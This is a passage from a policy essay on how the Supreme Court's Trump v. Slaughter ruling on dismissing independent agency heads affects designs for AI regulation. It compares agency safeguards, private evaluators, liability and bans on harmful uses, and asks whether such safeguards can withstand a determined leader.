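In an AI law, Congress could set an expiry date for the power to block releases and make the duty to publish test results permanent. The history of Section 215 of the Patriot Act suggests that the agency should also have to publish every use of its power, since legislators cannot sensibly vote on a practice that officials keep secret.

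### Trump v. Slaughter

Many proposals for AI regulation relied on an independent agency, whose heads a president could dismiss only for serious failings. In March 2025 Trump fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), including Rebecca Slaughter, because their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities, a reason the statute did not allow. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the statute's limits on dismissal violate the Constitution. They overruled a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, and reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be free to remove anyone who exercises it.

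The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists making rules for private parties, judging cases within the agency, and suing in federal court as powers the Court counts as executive. An AI regulator would need at least one of these powers. Even the most restrained version of Anthropic's plan, in which the agency can only sue, would let a president dismiss the agency's head for declining to sue a critic. Ben Rossen, a former FTC official now at OpenAI, wrote that the ruling "will have major implications for the future of AI regulation" (quoted in Axios' *What the Supreme Court's decision means for the FTC*, 2026).

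An AI regulator probably could not claim the protection from removal that Federal Reserve governors kept in a ruling the same day. The Court relied on the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which an AI agency lacks. According to the ABA Journal, Justice Clarence Thomas objected even to this exception, saying that the Court had never before upheld an injunction against a president's removal of an executive officer.

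An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the *Slaughter* ruling is misguided but changes little. Trump had already dismissed dozens of officials protected by similar statutes, which partly supports the second point. Legal protection also never guaranteed independence. Before the 1972 election, Richard Nixon pressed the Federal Reserve's chairman, Arthur Burns, for looser monetary policy without needing to fire him.

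Congress can use voting rules to make an AI regulator harder to misuse. Suppose a commission has five members, no more than three of them from one party, and needs four votes to block a model. If the president fires the two members from the other party, the remaining three cannot block a model from a company the president dislikes. But the president could also fire members to stop the commission from blocking a favoured company's dangerous model. The Congressional Research Service also warns that such rules can make an agency slow or unable to act.

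### Doing without a regulator

Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, sees the ruling as a reason to rely on private bodies instead of independent agencies. Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verification of AI models, takes the same view in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*. Private bodies would judge the science, and the government would still make the coercive decisions. A president cannot fire a private evaluator, and several competing evaluators are harder to pressure than one office.

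One reply to Freedman is that the Commerce Department had just taken two of Anthropic's models off the market over a single reported jailbreak, and would not have waited for evaluators to agree. Courts may well also treat a body that certifies AI evaluators under federal law as part of the government, even if it is private, and make its members easier to remove. The Supreme Court did both in 2010 to the board that Congress created to oversee auditors after the accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, although Congress had made it a private non-profit corporation.

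Liability would let injured people sue developers for damages. Officials would have little part in it, though a state attorney general can bring politically motivated suits under consumer law. But a company cannot pay for a catastrophe. If a model has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. A developer worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $50 million a year. That gives it a financial reason to spend only a twentieth of what the risk would justify on prevention. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but insurers also limit what they will pay. Liability can be combined with a regulator, and under Anthropic's framework compliance would not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law.

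Dwarkesh Patel prefers to ban only harmful uses of AI. This approach gives officials the least power to abuse, because refusing to do something is not a harmful use. However, it would not keep the weapons model off the market.

| Design | Could it stop the weapons model before release? | Could an official use it against the model that refuses surveillance? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework with all three optional safeguards | Only if an evaluator reports in time | With difficulty, and only through a court |
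| The same framework with none of them | Probably, if the agency notices the danger | Fairly easily |
| Private evaluators who cannot block releases | No, though a bad report might deter the developer | Only by pressuring the evaluators |
| Liability | No, though the threat of damages might deter the developer | Hardly, since nobody has been injured |
| Bans on harmful uses | No | No |

### A determined leader

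Each of these safeguards depends on people whom a determined leader can replace, frighten or bypass. The FTC is an example. Over more than a century, Congress gave the commission wide powers, and for most of that time it believed that presidents could not dismiss commissioners at will. Trump dismissed two of them, and the Supreme Court let him keep one, Slaughter, out of office while her case went on. The Court then struck down the protection against dismissal but left the commission's powers in place.

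Justice Neil Gorsuch and the three dissenters suggested that Congress might never have granted such broad powers without the protection. Gorsuch added that Congress might now need a veto-proof majority to take them back. Safeguards in an AI law could do harm in the same way, by persuading hesitant legislators to create a power that remains after the safeguards are gone. If the safeguards did make the AI law too hard to misuse, a leader could still turn to export controls.

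Defenders of safeguards can answer that most abuses are opportunistic and depend on being quick and quiet. In June, a single letter from a cabinet secretary was enough to take Anthropic's models off the market. To do the same under the framework with all its options adopted, an official would need a published finding, government lawyers willing to sign a lawsuit, and a judge who believed them. Any of these people could refuse, and refusals tend to become public.

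In February 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors to drop a corruption case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. Several resigned instead, and the dispute was front-page news within days. The judge did dismiss the case, but permanently, so the government could not threaten the mayor with reviving the charges. The resistance made the pressure public and removed some of the government's leverage, but the department still got most of what it wanted.

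This answer is fairly convincing for a leader who still worries about courts, elections and resignations, but it does not address what happened to the FTC, which kept its power after the safeguard was gone. Congress could reduce that risk by writing into an AI law that the power to block models ends if a court strikes down the safeguards attached to it. The law could also give the power an expiry date, in case officials ignore the safeguards. Anthropic's framework includes neither provision.
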